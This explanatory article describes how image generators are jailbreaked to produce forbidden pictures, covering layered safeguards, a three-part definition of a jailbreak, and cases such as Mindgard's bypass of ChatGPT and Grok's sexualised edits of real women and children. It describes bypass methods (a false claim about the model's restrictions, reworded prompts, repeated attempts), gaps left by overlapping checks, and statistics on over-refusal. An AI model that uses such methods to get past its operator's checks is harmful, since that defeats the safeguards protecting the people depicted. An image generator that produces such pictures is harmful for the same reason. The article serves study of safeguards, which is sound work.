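# Image jailbreaking: how image generators are made to produce forbidden pictures, and how this differs from jailbreaking a text model

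## How image generators work and where they refuse

An image generator produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Many generators can also alter an uploaded picture. Midjourney, made by a small company of the same name, is a well-known example. OpenAI built the DALL-E models and later the image tool that is now part of its chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI's generators produced more than 3 billion pictures a week in September 2026, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), and 4 billion a week by November, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI's new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026).

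The companies that run image generators forbid certain pictures, such as sexual images of real people, and have built checks to stop them. An image jailbreak is an input someone chooses, or a flaw someone exploits, to make the generator deliver such a picture anyway. How that can happen depends on the steps that turn a prompt into a picture and on where in that process the checks are applied.

### From prompt to picture

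Given a harmless prompt such as "a red bicycle against a yellow wall", an image generator first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. A text encoder then turns the tokens into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Training gives texts with similar meanings similar embeddings. "A crimson bike by a yellow wall" therefore has an embedding close to that of the original prompt, although a program that compares letters would rate the key words as quite different.

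The best-known encoder of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021 together with the first DALL-E. OpenAI trained its two halves, one for text and one for pictures, on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. Training moves each picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u||v|), which equals 1 when they point the same way. After training, the embeddings of a photograph of a red bicycle and of the words "a red bicycle" lie near each other in one shared space, so a text's embedding can indicate the kind of picture it describes.

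A second network has to make the picture itself, and most of the later DALL-E models did this by diffusion. In training, the developer takes a picture x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t rises, so the picture fades until only static remains. The network receives the noisy picture, the step number and the embedding of the caption, and estimates the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between that estimate and the noise that was added. To draw the bicycle, the generator reverses the process, starting from pure static and repeatedly estimating the noise and removing some of it, typically dozens of times. The rough layout appears before details such as the spokes. Many systems make each estimate twice, once with the embedding and once without, and exaggerate the difference between the two,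 which makes the picture match the prompt more closely.

DALL-E 2, from April 2022, used an additional network called the prior to turn the CLIP embedding of the text into a CLIP embedding of a plausible picture. The diffusion model then generated the image from that embedding.

An autoregressive generator instead produces the picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces a sentence. The first DALL-E is a good illustration because its dimensions are public. It represented a picture of 256 by 256 pixels as a grid of 32 by 32 tokens, 1,024 in all, each with 8,192 possible values. A network of 12 billion parameters, similar in design to the language model GPT-3, took in the caption and predicted the tokens one after another. The probability of a whole picture is then a product of many small predictions:

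p(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, prompt)

A decoder turned the finished grid into pixels.

OpenAI dropped this method for DALL-E 2 and returned to it in March 2025 with GPT-4o, a multimodal model, which handles pictures as well as text. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contrasts DALL-E, a diffusion model, with the new generator, an autoregressive model inside ChatGPT's own model. Earlier messages, uploaded photographs and the model's general knowledge can all shape the picture. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) claimed that the generator could place 10 to 20 different objects correctly, where other systems struggled with five to eight. It could also render legible text and diagrams. This control can also serve forbidden requests, and the addendum warns that, without safety controls, the generator could supply schematics for making weapons.

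OpenAI has not disclosed whether the successors work the same way. A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests and safeguards, and neither the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) nor the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) names an architecture. The 2025 launch post includes a picture of a whiteboard with a diagram in which a transformer's output passes through a diffusion stage to produce pixels, which would be a hybrid of the two methods. But the picture is there to demonstrate legible lettering, and OpenAI does not present the diagram as a specification.

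The successors plan more before they draw. Images 2.0 introduced a thinking mode that reasons about the prompt and can search the web before generating an image. Mediasat reported that developers can set how much Images 2.6 plans a scene.

### The restrictions along the path

The written policy determines which pictures count as violations, and it changes over time. OpenAI tried to stop DALL-E from depicting any public figure, but with GPT-4o it allowed adult public figures, subject to its other rules, and let them opt out. At the same launch, it added a refusal for pictures in the style of a living artist. Some rules also depend on context. OpenAI permitted hateful symbols in critical or educational settings, and violence in fiction, while it tried to prevent photorealistic gore in certain contexts. A check that enforces such rules has to judge a picture's purpose, which is much harder than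 detecting an object in it.

Filtering the training data takes effect before any user types a prompt. A model trained on few explicit pictures tends to draw them badly. For Images 2.5, OpenAI used classifiers to exclude or reduce harmful material, especially sexual content involving minors. Such filtering has side effects. After OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from DALL-E 2's training data, the model drew women less often. OpenAI guessed that women appeared more often in sexualised pictures, so the filter had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women.

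After a user submits a prompt, a check determines whether generation may start. Some early checks were plain lists of banned words. MIT Technology Review's *AI image generator Midjourney blocks porn by banning words* (2023) reported that Midjourney rejected prompts containing terms such as "placenta" and "cervix" but allowed "liver" and "kidney". The list would also have blocked a midwife who wanted a teaching poster showing the placenta. David Holz, Midjourney's founder, called the list a stopgap while the company improved its AI.

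OpenAI's checks have moved from classifiers towards language models. At the GPT-4o launch, the chat model could decline to call the image tool, and separate classifiers could block the prompt after the call. OpenAI measured the effect of the chat model's refusals on thousands of conversations from red-teaming, in which authorised testers try to make a system fail. The system avoided output that violated policy in 95.5 percent of cases with the other blocks alone, and in 97.1 percent with the chat model's refusals added. Over-refusal, the refusal of requests that the policy allows, rose from 5.9 to 14.4 percent. On prompts that imitated everyday use, both figures changed by less than half a percentage point. The extra refusals therefore mostly affected requests near the policy's boundary, which red-teamers concentrate on.

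Safety classifiers did this first screening for Images 2.0 in April 2026. By September, OpenAI described a large language model doing the policy checks for Images 2.5. The bicycle prompt passes that check and goes on to a second one, a monitor that inspects all text and pictures that reach the image tool. OpenAI describes the monitor as a multimodal model trained to reason about intent and content policy.

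A language model may also rewrite the prompt before the generator receives it. OpenAI confirmed in September 2022 that DALL-E 2 silently added words about gender or ethnicity to prompts that specified neither, to counter bias in the results. When DALL-E 3 arrived in ChatGPT, the chat model wrote the generator's prompt from the user's request. Rewriting can remove a forbidden element, such as a name. It also means the generator may receive different text from what the user typed, so a check that inspects only one version can miss something in the other.

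Developers can train a model to steer away from violating pictures. OpenAI trained Images 2.0 to turn a violating request into a safe picture when in thinking mode. The company then ran 3,112 prompts designed to elicit violating pictures, repeating them in thinking mode to collect enough data. An automated grader, using the consensus of ten judgements, classed 22.0 percent of pictures in the standard mode as violations, compared with 6.7 percent in thinking mode. Both figures count pictures before any blocking, so the difference lies in what the models produced. OpenAI credits the safety training, but thinking mode also adds reasoning and tools, and the test did not separate their effects from that of the training.

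The image check is the last chance to stop a picture. For Images 2.5, the monitor that inspected the inputs also inspects the finished picture before the user sees it. Uploaded pictures are checked both alone and together with the prompt, because a family photograph and a short instruction can each look innocent but together amount to a request for a malicious edit.

The checks on Images 2.0 largely overlapped. In the standard mode, the test produced 685 violating pictures, and the image check flagged 598 of them. The prompt check flagged 529, but only 60 of those had escaped the image check, so it made a modest addition. Neither check flagged the remaining 27. For Images 2.5, OpenAI reports that between 1.1 and 1.4 percent of its adversarial prompts ended in a violating picture that no check would have blocked.

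Developers have to choose how cautious each check should be. When GPT-4o's image generator launched, OpenAI did not allow edits of photorealistic children, so it built a classifier to sort uploads into three groups: no photorealistic person, an adult, or a child. In a test on almost 4,000 pictures, the classifier caught 97 percent of the photorealistic children, but only 80 percent of the pictures it labelled as showing a child did so. OpenAI had tuned it to treat borderline faces as children, so some young-looking adults could not edit photographs of themselves.

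Account enforcement acts against users. At the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI used a tool from the organisation Thorn to compare every upload with known child sexual abuse material. It reported confirmed matches to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such material, and banned the users. For biological risks in Images 2.5, automated systems and human reviewers look for patterns of misuse after the fact, and OpenAI suspends some of the accounts they find. Account enforcement can catch misuse that a single check would miss, such as a series of requests that each look acceptable but together attempt something forbidden, though it cannot remove pictures the user has already saved.

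OpenAI also adds metadata and invisible watermarks to its pictures. These help identify where a picture came from but do not stop anyone from making it.

OpenAI followed with Images 2.6 on November 4, 2026, adding animated GIFs and letting users reuse reference pictures without uploading them each time, according to ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026). OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for it. An image check on an animation has a sequence of frames to inspect, whereas earlier versions produced only single pictures.

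### Hosted services and open-weight models

Most of these layers exist only because the generator runs on its operator's computers. A user of ChatGPT or Midjourney sends a request and receives a picture or a refusal, but has no access to the parameters or the checks. Developers who use OpenAI's API, the interface through which other software calls its models, can write their own application around the generator, but their requests still run on OpenAI's machines.

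An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. The standard example is Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in 2022. Its developers supplied a check on finished pictures, but as separate software that a user could leave out. Users can also leave out any prompt check that comes with such a model, and they have no account to suspend. They cannot simply delete the effects of data filtering and of the generator's own training, because these have shaped the parameters. Even that protection is weak, since a user with suitable pictures can train the model further and teach it what the developer left out.

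How much a safeguard helps depends on where the model runs. A better image check makes a hosted service harder to jailbreak, but someone running a model at home can choose not to use the check.

### Midjourney and DALL-E today

Midjourney publishes its rules and penalties but little about how its system works. Its *Community Guidelines* require all content to be "Safe For Work", with no adult content or gore, and forbid pictures of real people that could be used to harass or defame them. The company says it automatically blocks some text and image inputs, but that an input which gets through is not necessarily allowed. This distinction between what the policy permits and what the checks catch matters for defining a jailbreak. Moderators may warn users, give them a time-out or block them. Anyone who tries to break the rules with the Editor, Midjourney's tool for altering pictures, faces suspension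 or a ban without a refund. ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents, recorded the same penalties in *Midjourney Community Guidelines* on September 11, 2026.

Midjourney acknowledges that a prompt will occasionally produce unsafe content by accident, and asks users to delete any such pictures they make and report those made by others. Its guidelines do not specify what kind of classifier automatically blocks content or how often it fails. Outsiders can learn about undocumented checks only by probing them, as researchers have done with DALL-E's filters.

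OpenAI has largely retired DALL-E 3. GPT-4o's image generator replaced it as ChatGPT's default in March 2025, though a dedicated DALL-E version of ChatGPT stayed available. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* set May 12, 2026 as the date when developers would lose access to DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. In August, Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* confirmed that this access had ended and reported that OpenAI would retire the dedicated version on August 30. Experiments on DALL-E 3 therefore describe a system that developers can no longer use, with a different generator and older checks than ChatGPT has now.

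Its successors do not last long either. As of November 2026, OpenAI plans to end access to GPT-Image-1.5 on December 1, 2026, and to GPT-Image-2, which developers received in April 2026, on February 10, 2027. It recommends GPT-Image-2.6 as the replacement for both.

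## What counts as an image jailbreak

The word "jailbreak" came to AI from computer security, where it means removing limits a vendor has built into a device or program. It may go back to a feature of Unix-like systems that confines a program to one part of the file system, and to the tools people used to break out of that "jail". iPhone owners made the word familiar by exploiting flaws in Apple's software to install programs Apple had not approved. Apple closed the flaws with updates, and owners looked for new ones. Games console owners did the same, and in 2011 Sony sued the hacker George Hotz and others for jailbreaking the PlayStation 3.

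Users of ChatGPT and similar chatbots then applied the word to prompts that made a model reveal its hidden instructions or write something its developer had trained it to refuse. Jailbreaking a phone takes special software and gives the owner lasting control of the device. Jailbreaking a model usually takes only typed words, but the user typically gets just an answer or a conversation, or a picture if the model is an image generator, and the restrictions still apply to everyone else.

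### Three conditions

In an image jailbreak, a restriction is in force, someone chooses an input or exploits a flaw to defeat it, and the generator delivers a picture that breaks the operator's written policy. Each of these conditions excludes some events that news reports and researchers call jailbreaks, so each needs justification.

An image jailbreak gets past a restriction that is in force, meaning that something is operating to stop the picture, however badly it works. Suppose that a publisher of children's books runs an image generator. If the publisher has no rule against pictures of dragons, a user who asks for a dragon and gets one is simply using the product. If the publisher forbids dragons but has no check and has not trained the model to refuse, the user has broken a rule but has not jailbroken the generator. OpenAI's generators have restrictions in force. In a letter on intimate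 images made without consent, published by Senator Jeanne Shaheen's office, OpenAI wrote that it maintains safeguards meant to stop erotic, sexual or otherwise adult pictures.

Under this condition, a company that enforces nothing cannot suffer a jailbreak, so counting only jailbreaks would make the most careless operator look safest. That is a good reason to count violating pictures as well. The two counts are still worth keeping separate because the repairs differ. A company with no check has to install one, while a company whose check was bypassed has to find out why it failed.

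The second condition is that the user must intend to defeat the check. If a user asks the publisher's generator for a knight in a valley and a dragon appears in the background, the violating picture is an accident, not a jailbreak. It is a jailbreak if the user is refused a dragon and reworks the request until one appears. The purpose need not be malicious, so a tester whom the publisher pays to find weaknesses can also carry out a jailbreak. The words "or exploited a flaw" cover cases that don't involve clever wording, such as using a product feature that passes requests to the generator without checking them.

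A prompt alone does not show the user's purpose, since two people can type the same words, one of them innocently. Purpose matters little to the engineer who repairs the check, but it matters a great deal when the operator decides whose account to suspend. The operator often has some evidence of purpose, because a run of refusals followed by small revisions looks quite different from a single odd result, but in borderline cases the operator will have to guess.

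The third condition is that the violating picture reaches the user. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 in its standard mode, only the 27 violating pictures that neither check flagged would count. If a prompt gets past the prompt check but the image check stops the picture, the prompt has still exposed a weakness, which a security engineer should record as a partial bypass. It does not count as a jailbreak because the user has not obtained anything that the operator meant to withhold.

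The harder objection to the third condition is that it lets the operator decide what counts as a violation. OpenAI once tried to stop all pictures of public figures and later allowed many of them, so the same portrait could be the result of a jailbreak one year and of an ordinary request the next. Two companies with different policies would also get different jailbreak counts from identical pictures. A fixed external standard of harm would avoid this, and researchers need one to compare generators. But such a standard measures how harmful the pictures are, and a generator can produce a harmful picture that its operator never tried to stop. Calling that a jailbreak would wrongly suggest that the generator had a safeguard against it.

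### Two readings and an ambiguity

Researchers use "jailbreak" in two ways, often without separating them. It can mean an input that gets past a filter, or an input that makes the generator produce a picture it should not. *Synthetic imaginaries of “sensitive” AI* (Pilipets and Geboers, 2025) uses both meanings. It first describes jailbreaking as eliciting responses that a model would typically avoid, and later as crafting prompts to circumvent the model's safety mechanisms.

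The same attempt can succeed under one definition and fail under the other. A prompt may get past the prompt check but produce a harmless picture, perhaps because the text encoder did not connect the words with the forbidden subject. This counts as a jailbreak if the test is getting past the filter, but not if the test is producing a forbidden picture. A plain request can also produce a forbidden picture because no filter stopped it, which counts only under the second definition. Any success rate therefore depends on which of the two events the researchers counted.

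Most research on bypasses needs both events at once. The OECD's *Researchers Bypass AI Image Generator Safeguards to Create NSFW Content* (2023), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes work at Johns Hopkins University on DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion in which prompts got past safety filters and produced sexual or violent pictures. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*, a survey of the field, put the combination into a formula. Slightly simplified, the attacker's problem is to

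maximise E[S_harm(M(x))] subject to S_tox(x) < ε

Here x is the input, M is the generative model, and M(x) is its output. S_harm scores how harmful that output is, and E is the average over the inputs the attacker uses. S_tox scores how openly objectionable the input looks, and ε is the threshold above which a filter would catch it. The attacker wants the most harmful output that an innocent-looking input can produce.

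The formula captures the tension in an attack well, since the wording that most clearly describes a forbidden picture is also the wording a filter is most likely to catch. Unlike the three conditions, it scores harm on a general scale and has no term for the operator's policy or the user's purpose. An innocent prompt that happened to yield a gory picture would therefore satisfy it, although Liu and colleagues describe the inputs as carefully crafted in their explanation.

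"Image jailbreak" has another meaning altogether. Some researchers use it for a picture that makes a vision-language model, a model that reads pictures and answers in text, write something it was supposed to refuse. The picture is then the tool, and the forbidden product is text. The survey by Liu and colleagues covers both kinds and labels each attack by what goes in and what comes out, which removes the confusion. For image generators, the relevant kind is any attack whose forbidden product is a picture, whether the attacker typed words, uploaded a photograph or did both. The label on the product no longer settles the matter, because a chatbot such as ChatGPT can both read pictures and make them. (Prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads, is a separate problem.)

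### A prompt that did not name its subject

In early May 2026, Mindgard, a British company that sells red-teaming, examined a prompt that people were sharing widely because it made ChatGPT produce funny or unsettling pictures. By changing a word or two, its researcher Jim Nightingale got pictures of gore, nudity and apparent sexual violence. The BBC, which reported the finding in June, saw some of the pictures and watched the method work on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model. The pictures included some of dead and restrained young women, and all the people shown were AI-generated adults.

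According to Mindgard's July account, *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, the prompt never asked for this subject matter. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told the BBC that the model had produced the pictures "of its own volition". A simpler explanation is that when a prompt leaves the subject open, the generator still has to draw something, and what it draws depends on its training and whatever else the prompt suggests. Nightingale thought the results reflected the pictures in the training data.

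The case meets the second condition because the input was chosen to defeat a restriction, though it may not seem to because the prompt didn't ask for gore. Mindgard acknowledges that the prompt contained a false claim about the model's restrictions, and the company deliberately changed the wording to see how far the pictures would go. Someone who shared the original prompt as a joke and received a bloody picture would have produced it by accident.

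Mindgard's finding counts as an image jailbreak because ChatGPT also meets the other two conditions. OpenAI had several layers of checks, and its published rules for the model exclude erotica, depictions of non-consensual sexual acts and extreme gore, except in settings such as news, science or art. Mindgard's prompt included no such setting.

Mindgard alerted OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. The researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got around the block. After the BBC made contact, OpenAI said it had investigated the trend and added safeguards against this type of prompt. The researchers replied that with further small changes the prompt still produced disturbing pictures. In July, Mindgard reported that a follow-up audit had found the same behaviour, and guessed that OpenAI had added a simple classifier without changing the model's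 underlying tendency. That could explain why the fix stopped one wording but missed similar ones, but Mindgard could not see OpenAI's checks, and a more elaborate check can also have gaps.

The July account also covered Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. Mindgard discovered on June 11 that the same prompt worked there, reported it the next day and again received an automated reply. Grok's pictures were more stylised, closer to horror films and men's magazines than to crime-scene photographs. In Axios' article *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, Garraghan suggested that the two companies' training material might explain the difference. When Axios tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused to generate a picture. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed.

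Those refusals are evidence that Grok had some restriction in force, but it is less clear that all its pictures violated one. Grok's terms of service warn that suggestive input may lead to sexual situations or violence in the output, and in January its app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. SpaceXAI, as Axios calls Grok's maker, may therefore have been willing to allow a nude picture of an invented adult. Mindgard called the pictures socially unacceptable, but socially unacceptable pictures don't necessarily violate the operator's policy. SpaceXAI did not respond to Axios.

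Mindgard has a commercial interest in showing that safeguards fail, but the BBC viewed the pictures itself, so it is hard to doubt that they exist. Neither Mindgard's account nor the press reports give the number of attempts behind the pictures, and it is unknown how often an ordinary user would get one.

### Grok's edits of real people

Six months earlier, Grok had produced sexualised pictures on a far larger scale. Starting in late December 2025, X users replied to photographs of women, and sometimes of children, by asking Grok's account to undress them or put them in bikinis. The account posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million pictures from Grok between December 31 and January 8, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

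They used AI models to classify 525,000 of the pictures, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the total were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a random sample of 20,000 to estimate that there were about three million sexualised images, including images of men and children. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which would mean more than 23,000 overall. The group's total is higher partly because its definition included any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear. Some of the subjects had also consented. According to KEYT, an American television station, researchers at Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, said adult performers may have started the trend by requesting pictures of themselves. The totals therefore can't be used as counts of violating pictures, though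 there were clearly a great many.

The evidence indicates that most Grok users did not need a bypass. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) reports 102 attempts to put people in bikinis during ten minutes of public requests on January 2. Grok complied fully with at least 21 and partly with seven more. The users typically said outright what they wanted, which people trying to evade a check do not usually do. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, analysed 50,000 requests and found that words such as "remove", "bikini" and "clothing" were very common.

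In a January 14 post quoted in Tom's Guide's *I'm not aware of it* (2026), Musk said he knew of no naked underage images from Grok and suggested another explanation, that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes do something unexpected. Some users may well have done that, but it cannot explain the requests that Reuters counted, because in those cases Grok produced what the user asked for.

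So the episode meets one or two of the conditions, depending on the picture. Grok's edits of children broke xAI's own acceptable use policy, and the many requests that Grok did not fulfil may mean that some check was running. But users typically didn't try to defeat a restriction; they asked for an edit and Grok made it. Calling this a jailbreak would blame ingenious users for a failure by xAI, which had released an editing tool to the public without an adequate check. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, and other organisations had warned xAI about this in August 2025.

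From mid-January, whether a picture counted as a jailbreak could depend on where someone made it. On January 8, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. The German broadcaster DW reported that on January 14 X announced technical measures to stop the account from editing real people into revealing clothing. A user who got around that block to obtain a bikini picture had jailbroken the generator, and TechSpot (2026) soon relayed reports that this was simple to do. But Conger and colleagues found that the measures did not cover Grok's own app and website, where a plain request still worked. They also found that the account on X now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Whether those pictures broke a rule against "revealing clothing such as bikinis" depends on how X interprets that phrase.

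Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and their colleagues fully clothed. *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that they asked openly for sexualised or humiliating edits, often adding that the person had not consented, which was a reason to refuse. Grok produced such pictures in 45 of 55 cases in mid-January and in 29 of 43 at the end of the month. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined the same or nearly the same prompts, so a working restriction was technically possible. Reuters did not ask for full nudity or explicit acts, so the results don't show how Grok would have handled those requests.

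### Removed checks, accidents and later edits

Someone who downloads an open-weight model such as Stable Diffusion can leave out the image check that comes with it. This closely resembles jailbreaking in the original sense, in which a phone's owner removes limits set by the developer. But Apple enforced its limits against phone owners, who had to find a flaw to remove them, while the developer of an open-weight model lets the person running it decide whether to use the check. If that person leaves it out, prompts no longer have to get past it.

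Liu and colleagues count more kinds of attack as jailbreaks. Their survey includes attacks by people with full access to a model, some of whom train it further to make it more compliant. There is a case for this, since such training can undo restrictions in the model's parameters. But retraining produces a different generator, whereas a jailbreak gets a forbidden picture from the generator as it is. The two also call for different defences, because improving a prompt check won't hinder someone who can rewrite the parameters. A researcher who runs Stable Diffusion with its check switched on and finds a prompt that defeats it has still carried out a jailbreak, since the definition doesn't require the model to run on a company's server.

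Accidents fail the second condition, as the example of the knight and the dragon showed. OpenAI drew this distinction when it brought DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT. According to The Decoder, the chat model rewrote prompts whose violations seemed unintentional and blocked the blatant ones. But if a user gets a violating picture by accident, notices which words caused it, and sends the same prompt again to get another, the second attempt is a jailbreak, because this time the user chose the prompt to defeat the restriction.

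In the last case, the generator makes a permitted picture and the user then alters it in other software. Someone might generate a portrait of an invented person and add something obscene with an ordinary photo editor. This fails the third condition because the generator delivered only the permitted picture. Liu and colleagues still list one jailbreak method that adds the harmful element after generation. There is some case for this, since the final picture may do as much harm as one that came straight from the generator, and a user who plans the edit in advance is evading the rules in spirit. But the operator's checks had no violation to catch in the generated picture. If the second program is itself an image generator with its own restrictions, the edit may be a jailbreak of that program. If the user takes both steps inside one product, as ChatGPT allows, the operator can inspect the result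 of each, and a violating final picture counts as a jailbreak in the usual way.

### Jailbreaking as a research method

The media scholars Pilipets and Geboers use the word differently. They wanted to learn how ChatGPT's restrictions reshape sensitive pictures, and they call their method "jail(break)ing" because they pushed the system towards its limits and then let it revise the request to fit those limits. They took 50 pictures from earlier research on social media, ten each on war, protest, art, memes and pornography. GPT-4o wrote a short story about every picture at the first attempt. But when the researchers asked for new pictures based on the stories, the system's content rules meant that 38 of the 50 stories had to be rewritten before all of them could be turned into pictures.

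The researchers then compared the old and new pictures and the keywords that GPT-4o assigned to them. Pleasant surroundings had usually replaced the forbidden element. A woman in lingerie became a woman in loungewear in a tidy room, and protest pictures that included neo-Nazis became scenes of multicultural harmony. The keyword "collaborative" often replaced "political", which was common for the original pictures of war and protest. Pilipets and Geboers call this tendency for mood and background to replace the subject "ambient amplification".

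None of this was an image jailbreak in the sense defined above, because the system delivered no violating picture and the researchers did not want one. Repeated prompting looks much the same from outside whether the aim is to defeat a restriction or to map it, so an operator that judged users only by their refused prompts might well suspend a scholar. The method can also reveal what a search for violations would miss. A jailbreak test counts a softened picture as a success for the safeguards, while Pilipets and Geboers ask what the softening removed, which in the protest pictures was the political conflict.

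Their evidence is suggestive but limited. The same model wrote the stories and chose the keywords, so its tendency to choose cheerful words could account for part of the change. They could not see the system's hidden instructions and had to infer what effect those instructions had. At least one of the stories dates from July 2024, months before GPT-4o's own image generator replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT, so some of the softening they attribute to GPT-4o may have come from the older generator and its checks.

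## The kinds of pictures sought

People use image jailbreaks to get both legal pictures and pictures that are a serious crime to make. Protest scenes and women in lingerie, two of the subjects that ChatGPT softened when Pilipets and Geboers requested them, are legal to depict in most countries. The same generators also have to block the criminal pictures.

OpenAI sorts the prompts in its safety tests into nine categories. The table gives the results for Sunburst, one of the two models behind Images 2.5, on prompts written to produce forbidden pictures.

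| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Violating picture, not blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
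| Other, such as religious figures | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |

Only about a tenth of sexual prompts ended in a safe picture, so the checks had to stop nearly all the rest. There were far fewer political prompts to stop, because nine in ten ended in a safe picture.

The percentages in the last column represent very few pictures. OpenAI does not give the number of prompts in each category, but the percentages fit totals of 193 sexual prompts and 39 extremist ones. If those totals are right, 0.52 percent is one picture and the 2.07 percent for Images 2.0 is four. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the old and new models in this column. The figures are therefore a poor guide to which category is hardest to police.

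### What the companies forbid

OpenAI, Midjourney and Google forbid most of the same things and differ mainly in how much the purpose of a picture matters. Midjourney's "Safe For Work" rule is the simplest, while OpenAI makes exceptions to its bans on erotica and extreme gore for settings such as news and art. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy (December 2024) forbids hate speech, intimate imagery without consent, content that facilitates self-harm or violent extremism, and sexually explicit content made for pornography or sexual gratification. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work.

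A history teacher who wants a realistic picture of wounded soldiers in a 1916 field hospital might therefore get it from OpenAI or Google without breaking a rule, but not from Midjourney. Midjourney's rule is easier to enforce because OpenAI and Google have to judge the user's purpose, and users can lie about it.

For pictures of real people, Google's policy forbids impersonation meant to deceive, whereas Midjourney's rule covers harassment and defamation. Both companies would probably allow an ordinary flattering portrait of a president, as would OpenAI unless the president had opted out.

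### Sexual pictures of adults

A nude picture of an invented adult usually breaks only the operator's rules. It shows no real person who could be harmed, though it may upset a viewer who did not want it or reach a child who uses the product. In the United States, it may also be illegal if it is obscene, which courts judge partly by community standards and partly by whether the work has serious artistic or other value.

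An intimate picture of a real adult can be a crime. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) examines the law on non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning intimate pictures of an adult that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. A Harvard white paper (Applied Social Media Lab, 2026) also counts threats to share such pictures as abuse, and describes how the abuse humiliates victims and often silences them.

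The law in England and Wales forbids more of this conduct than US federal law does. Under changes that Parliament made in 2023, it is an offence to share an intimate picture without consent or to threaten to, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 extended the criminal law to making one. These offences cover both real and synthetic pictures. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 criminalises distribution but not creation or possession. Someone who jailbreaks a generator to undress a colleague and keeps the picture private could therefore be committing an offence in England but not under the Take It Down Act, although some US states have laws of their own.

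The Take It Down Act also requires platforms to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. This helps victims who know that a picture exists and where it is, but it doesn't stop the generator from making another.

Both countries' laws depend on whether the person is identifiable, and Mai and colleagues point out that official guidance does not specify how close the likeness must be. A face swap uses a real person's face, but a wholly synthetic face is harder to judge because it may resemble someone in the training data. The paper describes a study of six face generators in which an automatic similarity measure matched synthetic faces to real ones in every dataset. People who reviewed the matches rejected some of them, and a few contained no visible face. Tattoos or skin marks might also identify a person whose face is hidden,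 but it is unclear whether anyone has tested this on synthetic pictures.

The same uncertainty affects an image check. An operator can compare pictures with a list of famous faces, but it has no such list for private people, such as classmates and former partners. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of AI nudification on 4chan, an anonymous message board, found that 55.78 percent of the people depicted, and 60.26 percent of those in videos, were not celebrities.

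Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, reports on a survey of more than 7,000 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. About 3.2 percent said they had made, shared or threatened to share sexual deepfakes, and 18 percent had deliberately viewed some. The 3.2 percent figure could well be too low, because people may be reluctant to admit to this. UNN's *One in 15 adults has experienced abuse involving AI-generated images* adds that those who shared such pictures most often gave fun or a joke as their reason. Google supported the research, and its employee Rebecca Umbach was a co-author.

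In the same survey, 7 percent of adults said they had been victims, and nearly nine in ten of those reported some effect on their lives. Men reported abuse more often than women (10.2 percent against 3.8 percent), which is surprising given how heavily Grok's users targeted women. One possible explanation is that the survey also counted threats, which reach the victim, whereas a woman may never learn that strangers are sharing a picture of her. The effects on women were generally worse. HealthDay's *Sexually Explicit Deepfakes Of Average Citizens Becoming More Common* (2026) reports that 42 percent of the women affected feared for their safety, compared with 18 percent of the men.

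Laws against these pictures may go unenforced. Monash Lens' *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers* describes interviews with ten perpetrators in Australia, none of whom had faced legal consequences. Ten people are too few to estimate a rate of prosecution, but the 15 victims the researchers interviewed also reported little or no help, even after going to the police.

### Sexual abuse material involving children

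Consent is irrelevant when a sexual picture shows a child. In England and Wales, making, possessing or sharing such a picture is a crime even if the child is not real. According to Mai and colleagues, the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers photorealistic synthetic pictures, while a 2009 law covers drawings, cartoons and other non-realistic images and sets a different threshold for what they must depict.

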